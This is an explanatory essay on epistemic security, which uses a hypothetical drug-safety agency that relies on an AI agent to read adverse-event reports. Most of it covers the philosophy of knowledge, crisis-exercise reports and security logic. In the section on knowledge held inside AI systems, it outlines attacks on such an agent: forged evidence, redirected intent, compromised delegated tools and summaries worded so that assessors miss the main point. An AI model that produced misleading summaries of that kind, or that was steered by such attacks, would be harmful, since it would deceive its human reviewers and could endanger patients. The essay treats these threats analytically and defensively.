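# Epistemic security and advanced AI: keeping knowledge sound, checkable and understandable

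## Knowledge, knowledge states and security

Epistemic security is the protection of the processes and capacities by which people and institutions form, check, share and correct knowledge. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge. "Security", as in computing, involves asking what needs protecting, and from whom. Researchers developed the term for democratic societies facing a crisis, but it applies more widely now that AI systems supply, store and produce much of what people know.

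Biologists can draw on more than 200 million protein structures predicted by a single AI model, AlphaFold 2, and many people ask chatbots everyday questions. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) asks whether people are justified in basing beliefs on such outputs, and where the justification would come from when even computer scientists struggle to explain why a system produced them. Epistemic security adds the practical question of whether people can keep that justification when a source is faulty or somebody is trying to corrupt it.

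### Belief, justification and knowledge

Philosophers traditionally start from the view that a person knows something only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) has an example that can be adapted to test these conditions. James is sitting in a park and believes that there is a dog in the field. If he merely guessed, and a dog happens to be there, his belief is true but not justified. Suppose instead that he sees a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, and the field is otherwise empty. His belief is now justified, since he has no reason to suspect a robot, but it is false. If a real dog is also there, a few feet from the robot but hidden from his view, his belief is both justified and true. But it is true only by luck, so most philosophers would deny that he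 knows there is a dog in the field.

Edmund Gettier made cases of this last kind famous in 1963. Philosophers have since proposed many further conditions to exclude the luck, but no definition has won wide acceptance. It is enough here that knowledge requires truth, belief and some warrant (whatever entitles someone to hold a belief, such as evidence or a reliable source) that connects the belief to the fact closely enough that the belief is not true by accident.

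Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief, and the disagreement has practical consequences for AI. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence. Process reliabilists hold that it is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce many more true beliefs than false ones. Someone who consults an AI system usually cannot follow how it reached its answer. For a reliabilist, this need not matter if the system is accurate. An evidentialist would ask what evidence the person has, and often the best available is the system's track record. Beisbart thinks AlphaFold 2's record is good enough to justify believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation, though any track record covers only the conditions under which it was compiled.

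### The drug-safety agency

One hypothetical case will serve as the example throughout. A national agency monitors the safety of medicines already on the market (pharmacovigilance). Patients, doctors and manufacturers send it reports of harm that followed the use of a drug. The agency must decide whether a widely used drug injures the liver, and whether to issue a warning. Patients will be harmed if it misses a real danger, but an unfounded warning will lead some to stop taking a medicine they need.

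Real agencies do this on a large scale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) says it previously handled about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, covering foods, cosmetics and medical devices as well as drugs. A single report is weak evidence. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) notes that the FDA's own disclaimer warns users that the data alone cannot establish how often a harm occurs or whether one product is worse than another. But the reports can reveal a signal, which is a cluster or pattern that might indicate an unknown risk.

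*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), by a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes the steps from reports to a warning. Staff collect the reports, sort them by urgency, enter the data, review their quality and assess them medically. Once a signal appears, they weigh it against everything else they know about the drug and the disease, then test it on independent data. If the evidence supports the concern, the agency changes the drug's labeling or writes to health professionals.

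CIOMS found that some AI tools were already in routine use, including software that spots duplicate reports. Language models were still being tested for summarizing case reports and searching safety documents. The imagined agency has gone further by letting one AI system read every report.

Its core is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and that writes by making such predictions repeatedly. The model's training data are the texts and other examples from which it learned. Retrieval from outside sources means the software searches documents or databases when a question arrives and adds what it finds to the model's input; here the sources are the report database and the medical literature. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking steps of its own, such as running a search, reading the results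 and deciding what to search for next. Written-out reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model produces before its answer.

For each drug, the agency's system searches the reports, writes out its reasoning and delivers a short summary with a recommendation. A small team of doctors and pharmacists, the assessors, reads the summary, looks up some of the original reports and makes the decision. CIOMS calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person can intervene in every decision the system contributes to.

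### Knowledge states, and whether an AI system has beliefs

A knowledge state is what a person, group or AI system knows or believes at a given time, together with the grounds for those beliefs and the confidence placed in them. For example, an assessor might think on Monday that a drug is fairly likely to injure the liver, because she has read forty reports and several patients recovered after they stopped taking it. By Friday she has learned that many of the forty patients also drank heavily, and both her grounds and her confidence have changed.

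An institution's knowledge state consists of what it has on record and what its procedures treat as settled. This can differ from the beliefs of everyone who works there. An assessor may suspect the drug for months before the agency holds any view of it, and the agency may keep a finding on record long after the people who made it have left. A full database is not enough for knowledge either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having good reason to believe something from believing it for that reason. In its example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighborhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it because a black cat crosses the street. An agency would be in much the same position if it had ten thousand unread reports of liver damage but issued its warning only because of a newspaper campaign.

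An AI system has a knowledge state in this sense only if it has beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems do not have beliefs. They describe text generation as a walk on a graph, where each point is a word or piece of a word, each connection has a learned probability of moving from one point to the next, and an answer is one path. They argue that nothing in this procedure separates true continuations from false ones, and that a larger model only estimates the probabilities more finely.

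*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the more limited conclusion that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. The philosopher Grindrod has argued that a model's words refer to things, because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that even if this is true, it does not follow that the model performs the mapping intentionally.

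The opposing approach starts from behavior. On the interpretationist view in philosophy, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test how well this assumption predicts what language models do, but leave open whether interpretationism is the right account of belief. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each model received 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a decision under stated stakes, such as a bet at 2:1 odds.

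If the model acts as though it holds a belief about the case, a single number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should account for all 16 responses. For yes-or-no decisions Smolin and Wilder assumed the following relation:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model chose "yes" on request j, logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants fitted to that request. When βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and the model switches from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" where logit(z) equals −αⱼ/βⱼ. The formula is deliberately rigid, because a sufficiently flexible one could encode any behavior in a single number. Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they estimated z from some of a model's responses and predicted the rest.

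For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Weaker models did much worse. With the best models, the method also worked on a field and a style of question not used in the fitting. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

This is good evidence that capable models give answers that are consistent with one another, at least on yes-or-no questions of this kind. It does not directly refute Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who grant that scale increases internal coherence but deny that coherence amounts to a grasp of the truth. A system, like a person, can be consistently wrong. But their account of a path through word probabilities describes the mechanism and leaves open whether those probabilities are organized around something that works as an estimate of the facts. Smolin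 and Wilder's results suggest that in the stronger models they are.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. Saying that the agency's system believes the drug injures the liver means that its probability estimates, recommendations and choices of what to look up next all fit that belief. It doesn't imply that the system is conscious or understands anything. This functional reading is enough here because an attacker who wants to prevent a warning cares about what the system will output and what the agency will then do.

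Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then had it continue from that point several times, and found that its beliefs had shifted meaningfully during the reasoning. An AI system's knowledge state therefore belongs to a particular run at a particular moment, and two assessors who consult the same system on the same day may find different states. The grounds for an AI system's knowledge state are also harder to establish than the grounds for a person's. CIOMS cautions that techniques for explaining an AI system's output produce plausible hypotheses about how the system reached it, but do not guarantee that they are correct.

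### What security adds to reliability

A source is reliable if it is right most of the time under the conditions it usually meets, and secure if it stays dependable even when somebody chooses the conditions to make it fail. If the agency's system misreads one report in a hundred, and the errors fall at random across all drugs and symptoms, they will rarely hide a pattern. But if a manufacturer discovers which phrasings cause the errors and uses them in every report it files about its own drug, the system becomes close to useless for that drug, even though its accuracy on ordinary reports has not changed.

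This problem resembles a case philosophers call Barn County. Henry drives through a county full of barn façades, built to fool motorists, and happens to look at the only real barn. His belief that he sees a barn is true, his eyesight is fine, and he has not relied on any false premise. Many philosophers still judge that he does not know he sees a barn, since he would have believed the same of any façade. If they are right, a forger can destroy knowledge without causing any false beliefs, by surrounding the genuine reports with fakes that the assessors cannot tell apart from them.

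Security specialists break such problems down using a few terms. An asset is anything that has value to an organization, according to the glossary of ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. An adversary is a person, group or government that does harm or intends to. A threat model states what needs protection, from whom or what, and what the attacker can do. NIST, the US standards institute, describes threat modeling in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side.

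For the agency, the asset might be its judgment about the drug and the evidence behind it. The adversary might be a rival manufacturer that can submit any number of reports through the public form but cannot get into the database, so locking the database would not stop it. If the adversary is instead an employee who can edit records, a log of every change becomes one of the main defenses, and screening new reports hardly helps.

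Not every threat has an adversary behind it. One of NIST's definitions of a threat takes in any event or condition that could cause the loss of an asset, which leaves room for accidents and slow decline. The agency's knowledge of the drug could fail in at least these ways:

- Somebody alters records already in the database, for instance by changing a dose or deleting a death.
- Somebody sends in forged reports about patients who do not exist.
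- The records are sound but the system's summary misleads the assessors. CIOMS warns that language models can produce false output that is coherent enough to deceive the people checking it.
- The system detects a real pattern for which the staff have no concept, so that they can neither understand the finding nor test it.
- The staff can no longer check the system's work. CIOMS expects that automation may leave drug-safety teams smaller and less experienced.

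## How epistemic security has been defined

Researchers developed the term "epistemic security" to describe whole societies. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a society's epistemic security as its ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. Seger and colleagues wanted democracies to be able to make timely decisions and act on them together, especially in a crisis. For example, a safe vaccine can end an epidemic only if enough people trust it and take it.

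Under this definition, epistemic security means protecting processes, so a single false belief is not necessarily a failure. A false rumor about a drug does not make a society insecure if doctors, journalists and regulators catch it before it does much harm. But a society where few false stories are currently circulating can still be insecure if nobody could stop one from spreading.

### Four trends behind the 2020 definition

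The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the British defense ministry's science laboratory ran the workshops behind the report, in collaboration with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Participants worked through six imagined crises: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake-news campaign, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, they drew a systems map, a diagram of the groups involved and how they influence one another. In the health-crisis map, which appears in CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, adversaries are red, groups fighting the crisis are blue, the public and other affected groups are green, and places where somebody could intervene are yellow.

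Four trends kept turning up. First, information is now so abundant that attention is scarce. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), by one of the report's authors, notes that scholars were already complaining about this in the 13th century. Today, though, governments, journalists and interest groups compete for attention, often by appealing to emotion. Second, insular communities form easily online and reject whatever challenges their views. Third, falsehoods can reach far more people than before, whether they come from adversaries, who deceive on purpose, or blunderers, who spread them by accident or with good intentions. Fourth, people find it harder to judge which sources deserve trust because the usual cues no longer work well. For example, bots can make a fringe opinion look popular, and a synthetic voice lacks the small tics that reveal a liar.

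The Star's example of a blunderer is a vaccine researcher who makes a well-meant but slightly alarmist comment in an interview, which social media users turn into an anti-vaccination campaign. Counting such people as a threat makes epistemic security wider than defense against attack, and makes countermeasures harder to design. For example, CSER suggests fining information organizations that skip minimum fact-checking. That could deter careless outlets, but it might also stop a small medical newsletter from printing a doctor's early, unproven worry about a drug. Seger and colleagues recommend mapping the whole system before intervening because a fix for one weakness can make another worse.

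How much epistemic security a society needs depends on the dangers it faces. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that epistemic security deserves priority among global catastrophic risks (GCR) even if conditions are not especially bad and are not about to get much worse, because the threshold of epistemic security a society needs to prepare for and respond to its risks is rising. Similarly, a drug-safety agency that works as well as it did thirty years ago could fall below its threshold if new drugs now reach millions of patients within weeks of approval.

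### The Demos and CETaS crisis exercise

In *Epistemic security 2029* (2025), the British think tank Demos describes the aim as securing healthy information supply chains within the UK and making them resilient to adverse influences. Demos then ran a new exercise with the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). The resulting report, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), by Seger and five co-authors, defines epistemic security as "a society's collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". While the 2020 definition was about averting threats, this one describes an ability that a society can lack even when nothing threatens it.

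Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes how the exercise worked. In September 2025, 30 experts from industry, academia and government developed four crisis scenarios. In one, deepfakes and coordinated disinformation falsely blame a minority community for a far-right chemical attack. In another, corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence bring down the legal system. A third has a foreign technology superpower using its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services in the UK. The fourth is a bank run, which unfolds as follows:

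1. Hostile states wear down confidence in British financial institutions over a long period, using trolls, targeted disinformation and reporting that exaggerates real problems.
2. Small but real thefts from bank accounts come to light.
3. The thefts are presented as proof of a cover-up, and people stop believing official reassurances.
4. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures.
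5. Customers rush to move their money, and the banks' digital systems buckle.
6. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, which the public takes as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

Fact-checkers would struggle to stop this sequence because the thefts and the failing apps are real. By the last step, the belief that the banks are in trouble has become partly true because enough people acted on it. Seger cites a small precedent from 2019, when WhatsApp rumors that Metro Bank was unstable led customers to withdraw money. The bank was solvent, but its falling share price made the rumors credible. This precedent supports the early steps better than the late ones, since the withdrawals did not bring down the financial system.

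The experts then laid possible interventions over the maps. Seven areas came up in all four scenarios:

- local and regional news
- media and information literacy
- provenance of content and data (the record of where something came from and how it was changed), for instance through digital signatures and watermarks
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- management of risks from AI
- crisis protocols for online platforms
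- government planning that covers failures of information as well as physical emergencies

An exercise like this can reveal routes to disaster that nobody had put together before and show that one measure would interrupt several of them, but it can't show how likely any of them is. If the first of the six steps in the bank run had an 80 percent chance of happening, and each later step had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 26 percent. At 50 percent per step, it would be under 2 percent. Adding realistic detail makes a story more convincing but makes that exact story less probable, although a bank panic could come about in other ways.

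Seger writes that in similar exercises the authors anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics like those of the 2024 Southport riots in England, where false stories about an attacker's identity spread while official information was delayed. The pandemic case is fairly impressive. A 2018 scenario had already combined a pandemic with speculation about its origin, widespread disinformation and extra strain on health services, according to distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), a newsletter issue about the report. But many people expected a pandemic sooner or later, and judging the forecasts means also counting the scenarios that did not come true. The seven areas are also expert judgments about what would help, and nobody has yet tested them against a real crisis. People who study disinformation for a living may be inclined to see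 it as a root cause of most crises.

### Neighboring terms

Several other terms cover much of the same ground, and writers do not use them consistently. The table gives the usual emphasis of each.

| Term | Whose knowledge | What needs protecting | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic security | A society's | The processes that produce, distribute and assess information | Adversaries, blunderers and weaknesses in the system itself |
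| Information integrity | That of anyone who relies on published information | The quality of content | False or manipulated content |
| Cognitive security | That of individuals and groups whom somebody wants to influence | How people interpret information and make up their minds | Manipulation, often by hostile states |
| Epistemic resilience | That of individuals and communities | The ability to go on judging well, and to recover from error | Shocks of any kind, including over-reliance on AI |

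The distinction between information integrity and epistemic security comes from *Epistemic security*, a guide by the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), a network of organizations that support journalism. In the guide, information integrity concerns the quality of content, and epistemic security concerns the stability of the whole knowledge system. The distinction is already becoming less clear, because the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Information Integrity* (2026) treats information integrity as systemic too, with four layers: creation, consumption, design and distribution, and the incentives of the wider ecosystem.

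Cognitive security focuses on the person someone is trying to influence. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) adopts a NATO research center's view that states and companies now compete over how people interpret events and whom they accept as an authority. The paper concludes that controls on AI models and institutional oversight are not enough, and that protection must also operate where people interact with AI systems. Work on resilience emphasizes education more. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) recommends teaching people to question and probe AI outputs, designing interfaces that show how certain a claim is, and investing in librarians, editors, academics and journalists. Resilience is better seen as part of epistemic security than as a rival to it. Seger defines epistemic security as the resilience of a society's epistemic systems to harmful interference.

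The differences matter most when deciding what to examine. Suppose someone floods the drug-safety agency with forged reports of liver damage. Information integrity concerns whether the reports are genuine. Epistemic security mainly concerns whether the agency, the medical journals and the press would together discover the forgery before patients were harmed. Cognitive security concerns the assessors, and whether the forgers chose details that play on their fears. If the agency issued a mistaken warning anyway, its resilience would depend on how fast it withdrew the warning and whether patients went back to taking their medicine.

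Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin connect epistemic security more closely to the health of democracy in *Verification, deliberation, accountability* (2025). They describe it as a society's collective ability to keep its knowledge safe, and argue that democracy needs verification, deliberation and accountability. The Ecologist's *Speaking truth to power* summarizes these as a shared commitment to evidence, the capacity to reason together in good faith, and the ability to hold power to agreed standards. Each function can be substantial, performative or simulated. In the drug-safety agency, verification would be substantial if the assessors read the original reports and sometimes overruled the AI system. It would be performative if they approved the system's summaries without reading them, and simulated if the agency announced a review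 that never took place.

Definitions built around information tend to leave out accountability. Macguire writes in *Verification, Disordered Discourse, and the Repair of Democratic Reality Webinar*, Bellingcat's notice for a course on the framework, that democracy fails "when reality loses its leverage". Patients would be no safer if everyone in the agency knew that the drug injures the liver but nobody could make the agency act.

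### United in error, or right by luck

Suppose a country blocks foreign influence campaigns, its people trust the national broadcaster and the drug regulator, and everyone agrees that a certain drug is safe. The drug actually injures the liver, but the trials included almost no older patients and nobody has looked into it since. When the government recommends the drug, the whole country cooperates.

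Seger's 2023 paper defines epistemic security as resilience to harmful interference. By that definition, this country seems secure, since nobody has interfered. It falls short of the 2026 definition, at least for this drug, because it has not produced reliable information. The answer is less certain under the 2020 definition. Seger and colleagues include internal vulnerabilities among the problems, and one of their four trends is insular communities that reject unwelcome information. So the country is insecure if doctors have reported liver damage and it has ignored them. If no doctor has noticed anything yet, and the regulator would listen to one who did, the country seems secure even though it is wrong about the drug.

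That seems right, because no society can avoid every error, but it can keep open the means of finding and correcting its errors. A definition should therefore mention correction explicitly, and a focus on crises can obscure this need. CSER observes that people are less likely to act together if they do not share a belief about the nature of a crisis. But a shared belief can be false, and a government could produce one by silencing its critics. Higgins and Martin's requirement that people be able to see and trust the three functions has a similar weakness, because the public may have watched the drug trials closely and trusted them completely, yet still have come to a false belief.

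The opposite case is a society that is right by luck. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger describes getting an emergency text message that warns of a nuclear strike on the nearest city, at a time when fakes are so common that the recipient can't tell whether to believe it. If the message is genuine and everybody believes it and leaves, the outcome is good, and a survey comparing people's beliefs with the facts would find no errors. But they would also have fled from a fake, just as Henry in Barn County would have taken any façade for a barn. Seger rules this case out by requiring that people be able to distinguish fact from fiction, and trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. The word "assess" in the 2020 definition has a similar effect.

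These two cases also expose gaps in proposed measurements. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) lists five, including the share of widely seen media with verifiable provenance, the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic, and how far people's beliefs shift when researchers show them synthetic content under controlled conditions. The last would detect the problem in the lucky city, because it tests what people would believe if the message were fake. None of the three would detect the problem in the country united in error, because the published trials of its drug are authentic and everyone agrees that they are, even though they studied the wrong patients.

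AI systems make it harder to judge whether a true belief is lucky. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "epistemia" to mean a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, and they argue that it persists even when the system's answers are accurate. A process reliabilist could object that people who believe a dependable system are not lucky. If a million people ask the same chatbot whether the drug is safe and it answers such questions well, they may well know the answer. But if a change to the model reversed its answer next month and they believed the new one just as readily, their knowledge would depend on whoever controls the model, which is a question of security even if the answers so far have been excellent.

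### Knowledge held inside AI systems

Most of this work treats AI as a problem for human communication. The 2020 workshops covered language software and recommendation algorithms that make sources harder to judge. Of the seven areas from 2026, the one on AI concerns how advanced systems can distort knowledge production. The legal scenario is the closest to the drug-safety agency, because people in the scenario depend on digital records they cannot verify, but the knowledge at stake is still in the records. Demos' *Epistemic Security* (August 2026) again deals with Britain's information supply chains, and adds unaccountable corporate power and dependence on foreign suppliers as concerns.

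Some recent proposals focus more closely on the AI system itself. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that developers publicly log significant updates to a model and retract outputs that prove false, much as a journal retracts a paper. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats people's incomplete understanding of AI agents as something an attacker can exploit, and describes four kinds of attack. In the agency, an attack on intent might lead the system to clear its backlog quickly instead of looking for harm. An attack on evidence could use forged reports. An attack on delegation could get the system to pass a search to a compromised tool, and an attack on human comprehension could produce a summary worded so that the assessors miss the main point. The paper proposes keeping the system's security-relevant actions limited, backed by evidence, suited to each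 person's role and open to challenge, even when nobody fully understands the system.

This protects the part that people understand, but it leaves open what to do about a finding that an AI system relies on and nobody has yet put into words. Suppose the agency's system has found a real pattern of liver injury that matches no existing diagnosis, and its summary includes only a warning that the risk is elevated. Nobody has lied or forged a report, and a map of the information supply chain would show nothing wrong. Yet the assessors cannot test the finding or tell whether somebody has tampered with it.

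## What information security can and cannot protect

Information security protects information and computer systems against misuse, which routinely includes checking whether somebody has tampered with a record. A drug-safety agency needs these methods. But they protect data, and people who rely on intact data can still believe something false.

### The standard properties

Security specialists traditionally aim for confidentiality, integrity and availability, the "CIA triad", and authentication supports all three.

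| Property | Definition | In the drug-safety agency |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | "Preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure" | Outsiders cannot read patients' names |
| Integrity | Guarding against improper modification or destruction of information | Nobody can delete a death from the database unnoticed |
| Availability | "Ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information" | The assessors can open the reports on the day they must decide |
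| Authentication | Verifying the identity of a user, process or device, or the source of a message | A report in a hospital's name really came from that hospital |

These definitions come from NIST's glossary entries *confidentiality* and *integrity*, its entry on authentication and, for availability, the Open Source Security Foundation's page *CIA Triad*, which reproduces NIST's wording.

Integrity sounds closest to knowledge, but security teams normally use the term narrowly. NIST lists more than twenty definitions, and nearly all concern alteration or loss. One exception comes from satellite navigation, where integrity measures how far users can trust that the information a provider supplies is correct, and includes timely warnings when they should not use it. The agency would want something similar from its AI system.

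Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, distinguishes data integrity from source integrity and correctness integrity. Data integrity concerns whether values have stayed the same, source integrity concerns how trustworthy their source is, and correctness integrity concerns whether the information they represent is accurate and consistent. Shirey warns that the term "correctness integrity" is neither well known nor precisely defined. If a hospital enters a dose as 50 milligrams instead of 5, and the database preserves the 50 for years, the record is still wrong despite its perfect data integrity.

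Even data integrity services mostly detect and report changes rather than prevent them. Shirey points out that no service can prevent every change unless the system is free of errors and no malicious user has access. Which changes a service detects depends on the mechanism. A parity bit, one of the simplest, records whether a message contains an odd or even number of ones, so it reveals one flipped bit but misses two, because the second flip restores the parity. Cryptographic checks are far stronger, but they too only compare a stored value with an earlier one, so they can't show whether a patient's record was accurate in the first place.

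### Confidentiality as a claim about knowledge

Some security properties are claims about what someone knows. In *Knowledge and Security*, Pucella (2013) interprets confidentiality to mean that only authorized agents know a piece of information, anonymity to mean that nobody knows who performed an action, and authentication to mean that an agent knows who they are dealing with.

Researchers make such claims exact with possible-worlds logic, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. An agent A knows p when p is true in every situation that A cannot tell apart from the actual one. Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, gives the version that computer scientists use for networks. A run r is one complete possible history of the system, and A's local state r_A(t) is everything A has to go on at time t. Then:

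A knows p at (r, t) ⇔ p is true at every (r′, t′) where r′_A(t′) = r_A(t)

The more situations A can rule out, the more A knows. Anything A knows is true, because A can never rule out the actual situation.

Under this definition, an assessor who reads a genuine report does not know that the patient it describes exists if a forger could have sent her exactly the same text, because she cannot rule out a situation in which there is no such patient. Many philosophers similarly conclude that Henry lacks knowledge in Barn County.

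Confidentiality of p against an eavesdropper, Eve, means that Eve never knows p. At every moment, some situation that looks the same to her must make p false. Pucella illustrates this with a card puzzle. Alice and Betty each draw three cards from a pack of seven, and Eve gets the last card. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's cards but can speak only in front of Eve. Suppose Alice holds 1, 2 and 3, Betty holds 4, 5 and 6, and Eve holds 7. The Seven Hands protocol works as follows:

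1. Alice announces seven possible hands, one of which is hers: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. She fills in a fixed pattern after randomly shuffling the four cards she does not hold, and reads the hands out in random order.
2. Betty looks for a hand that shares no card with her own. Only 123 qualifies, so she knows Alice's cards and, by elimination, that Eve holds 7.
3. Betty announces that Eve holds 7, and Alice works out that Betty holds 4, 5 and 6.

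Eve can rule out the three hands that contain her own card, which leaves 123, 145, 246 and 356. Each card from 1 to 6 is in exactly two of these hands and missing from the other two, so Eve can't tell whether Alice or Betty holds it. She learns nothing more from Betty's announcement, because she can already see her own card, so Alice and Betty have kept their secret without encryption.

Pucella slightly overstates the protocol's secrecy in writing that Eve learns nothing about the hands. Alice's announcement lets Eve rule out all but four of the 20 hands Alice could have held. Eve's chance of guessing the whole hand therefore rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4, although her odds on any single card are still even. The protocol hides who holds each card but not everything about the deal, so a proof of confidentiality guarantees secrecy only for the facts it covers.

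### Protecting what honest people know

Confidentiality limits what an attacker knows. The agency also needs a guarantee about what its own staff know, which a system can fail to provide even if it keeps every secret. In another of Pucella's examples, Alice asks a trusted server for a key to use with Betty, but an attacker called Trudy intercepts the messages and answers in Betty's name. Trudy lacks the keys to read what Alice sends, but Alice now believes that she shares a key with Betty, who does not know that the exchange took place. Alice and Betty can prevent this by each sending a fresh random number and getting it back encrypted under the new key.

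The Dining Cryptographers protocol has a similar weakness. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has anonymously paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether the NSA paid, but without exposing a colleague who did. Each pair tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each diner then announces whether the two coins she saw match or differ, except that a diner who paid announces the opposite. If the NSA paid, the number of "differ" announcements is even, since each coin affects two announcements. If a diner paid, the number is odd, but the other two cannot tell which colleague paid.

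Now suppose that the NSA paid and Charlene, one of the diners, lies about her coins. The count becomes odd, so Alice and Betty each conclude that a colleague paid. No secret has leaked, but both of them believe something false. Even if everyone had been honest, Alice could not know that the NSA paid, because she would hear the same announcements if Betty had paid and Charlene had lied.

We can use the same logic to define a positive counterpart to confidentiality, which we call protected knowledge. We introduce it for comparison, and standard glossaries have no entry for it. The definition uses a fact p, a person or institution A, a deadline t₀ and a threat model. Let R be the set of all runs that the threat model allows, including those in which the attacker does nothing.

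A has protected knowledge of p ⇔ in every run in R where p is true, A knows p at every time t ≥ t₀

This means that if the drug injures the liver, the agency knows it by the deadline and continues to know it, whatever an attacker within the threat model does. Knowledge is also defined by comparing situations across all of R, so the agency must be able to rule out every history in which the drug is harmless and an attacker has produced the same evidence.

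Secrecy and protected knowledge therefore have opposite requirements. Secrecy requires that many situations look alike. For example, some policies for systems that hold classified data require that every possible history has a counterpart in which nothing secret happened, and that a user with low clearance can't tell the two apart. Knowledge of p is protected only if an attacker cannot create a situation that looks the same to the person who knows p but in which p is false.

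If a threat model assumes that attackers can do too much, protected knowledge becomes impossible. Computer scientists call a component "byzantine" if it can give false information and break the rules in any way at all. Kuznets reports a proof that if any component can be byzantine and its records can be false, no agent can know that a particular event took place, even in a run where every component works properly. The proof formalizes the brain in a vat, the thought experiment in which all of a person's experiences are fake. *The Persistence of False Memory* (2020) extends the result to systems with perfect clocks.

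One way around this is to require only belief, which Kuznets uses as a weaker notion than knowledge. An agent A believes p if A knows that if A is working correctly, then p is true. An agent that believes p in this sense and is in fact working correctly is right about p, which is enough to act on.

Limiting how many sources an attacker can corrupt also helps. If at most f sources are faulty, the same message from f + 1 different sources must be true, because at least one of them is sound. For example, if no more than two laboratories are corrupt and three report that a batch of the drug contains a contaminant, the agency can rely on the finding. But this works only if the three are different laboratories and a sound laboratory reports only what it knows. A manufacturer that can open accounts under invented names can easily get past the rule.

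Requiring that the agency never lose its knowledge may also be too strict. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) studies networks of devices such as drones and sensors. It defines "epistemic resilience" as regaining accurate beliefs within a maximum time after a disturbance, then keeping them for at least a minimum time. The agency might similarly accept being misled for up to thirty days if it then stays right for a year. That is more realistic for a human institution, although patients could be hurt during the thirty days.

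Each device in this design predicts its next observation and registers a contradiction if its predictions are too far off too often. This would catch a sudden flood of forged reports but would probably miss a forger who kept the numbers close to what the agency expected.

### The cost of checking, and the trouble with ideal reasoners

Engineers can check many security requirements by examining each possible run of a system separately. A safety property, for example, requires that the system never reach a bad state, so a checker can look for a bad state in each run. But checking runs separately can't establish whether someone knows a fact, because that depends on what happens in other runs that look the same to her.

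A tiny program from Pucella's survey shows the difference. It has a secret number h and a public number l. If h is 0, the program adds 1 to h, and otherwise it adds 1 to l. When l starts at 0, it ends at 0 if h started at 0, and at 1 if h started at 1. Neither run looks faulty by itself, and only comparing the two reveals that anyone who can see l at the start and the end can work out whether h started at 0.

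Checking claims that are only about what agents know takes time polynomial in the size of the model, which is often manageable. Checking is much harder when the claims also involve time, as in "A goes on knowing p". If agents remember their whole history and share a clock, and the logic includes the operator "until", the checking time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Restricting the claims can help. Alshammari and Bennis prove that if the claims have explicit time limits, checking a finite stretch of time is enough.

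Pucella notes that, in practice, tools often replace claims about knowledge with safety properties that are easier to check. For example, the agency could require that no report enter the database without a valid signature, and a program could test this on every run. This rule would be useful, but passing the test would not mean that the assessors know anything about the drug.

Possible-worlds logic also assumes an ideal reasoner, one who knows every logical consequence of what she knows. A security proof that uses this logic therefore overstates the reasoning ability of the person it describes. This is safe when that person is an eavesdropper, because if an ideal reasoner in Eve's place could not work out who holds a card, the real Eve cannot either.

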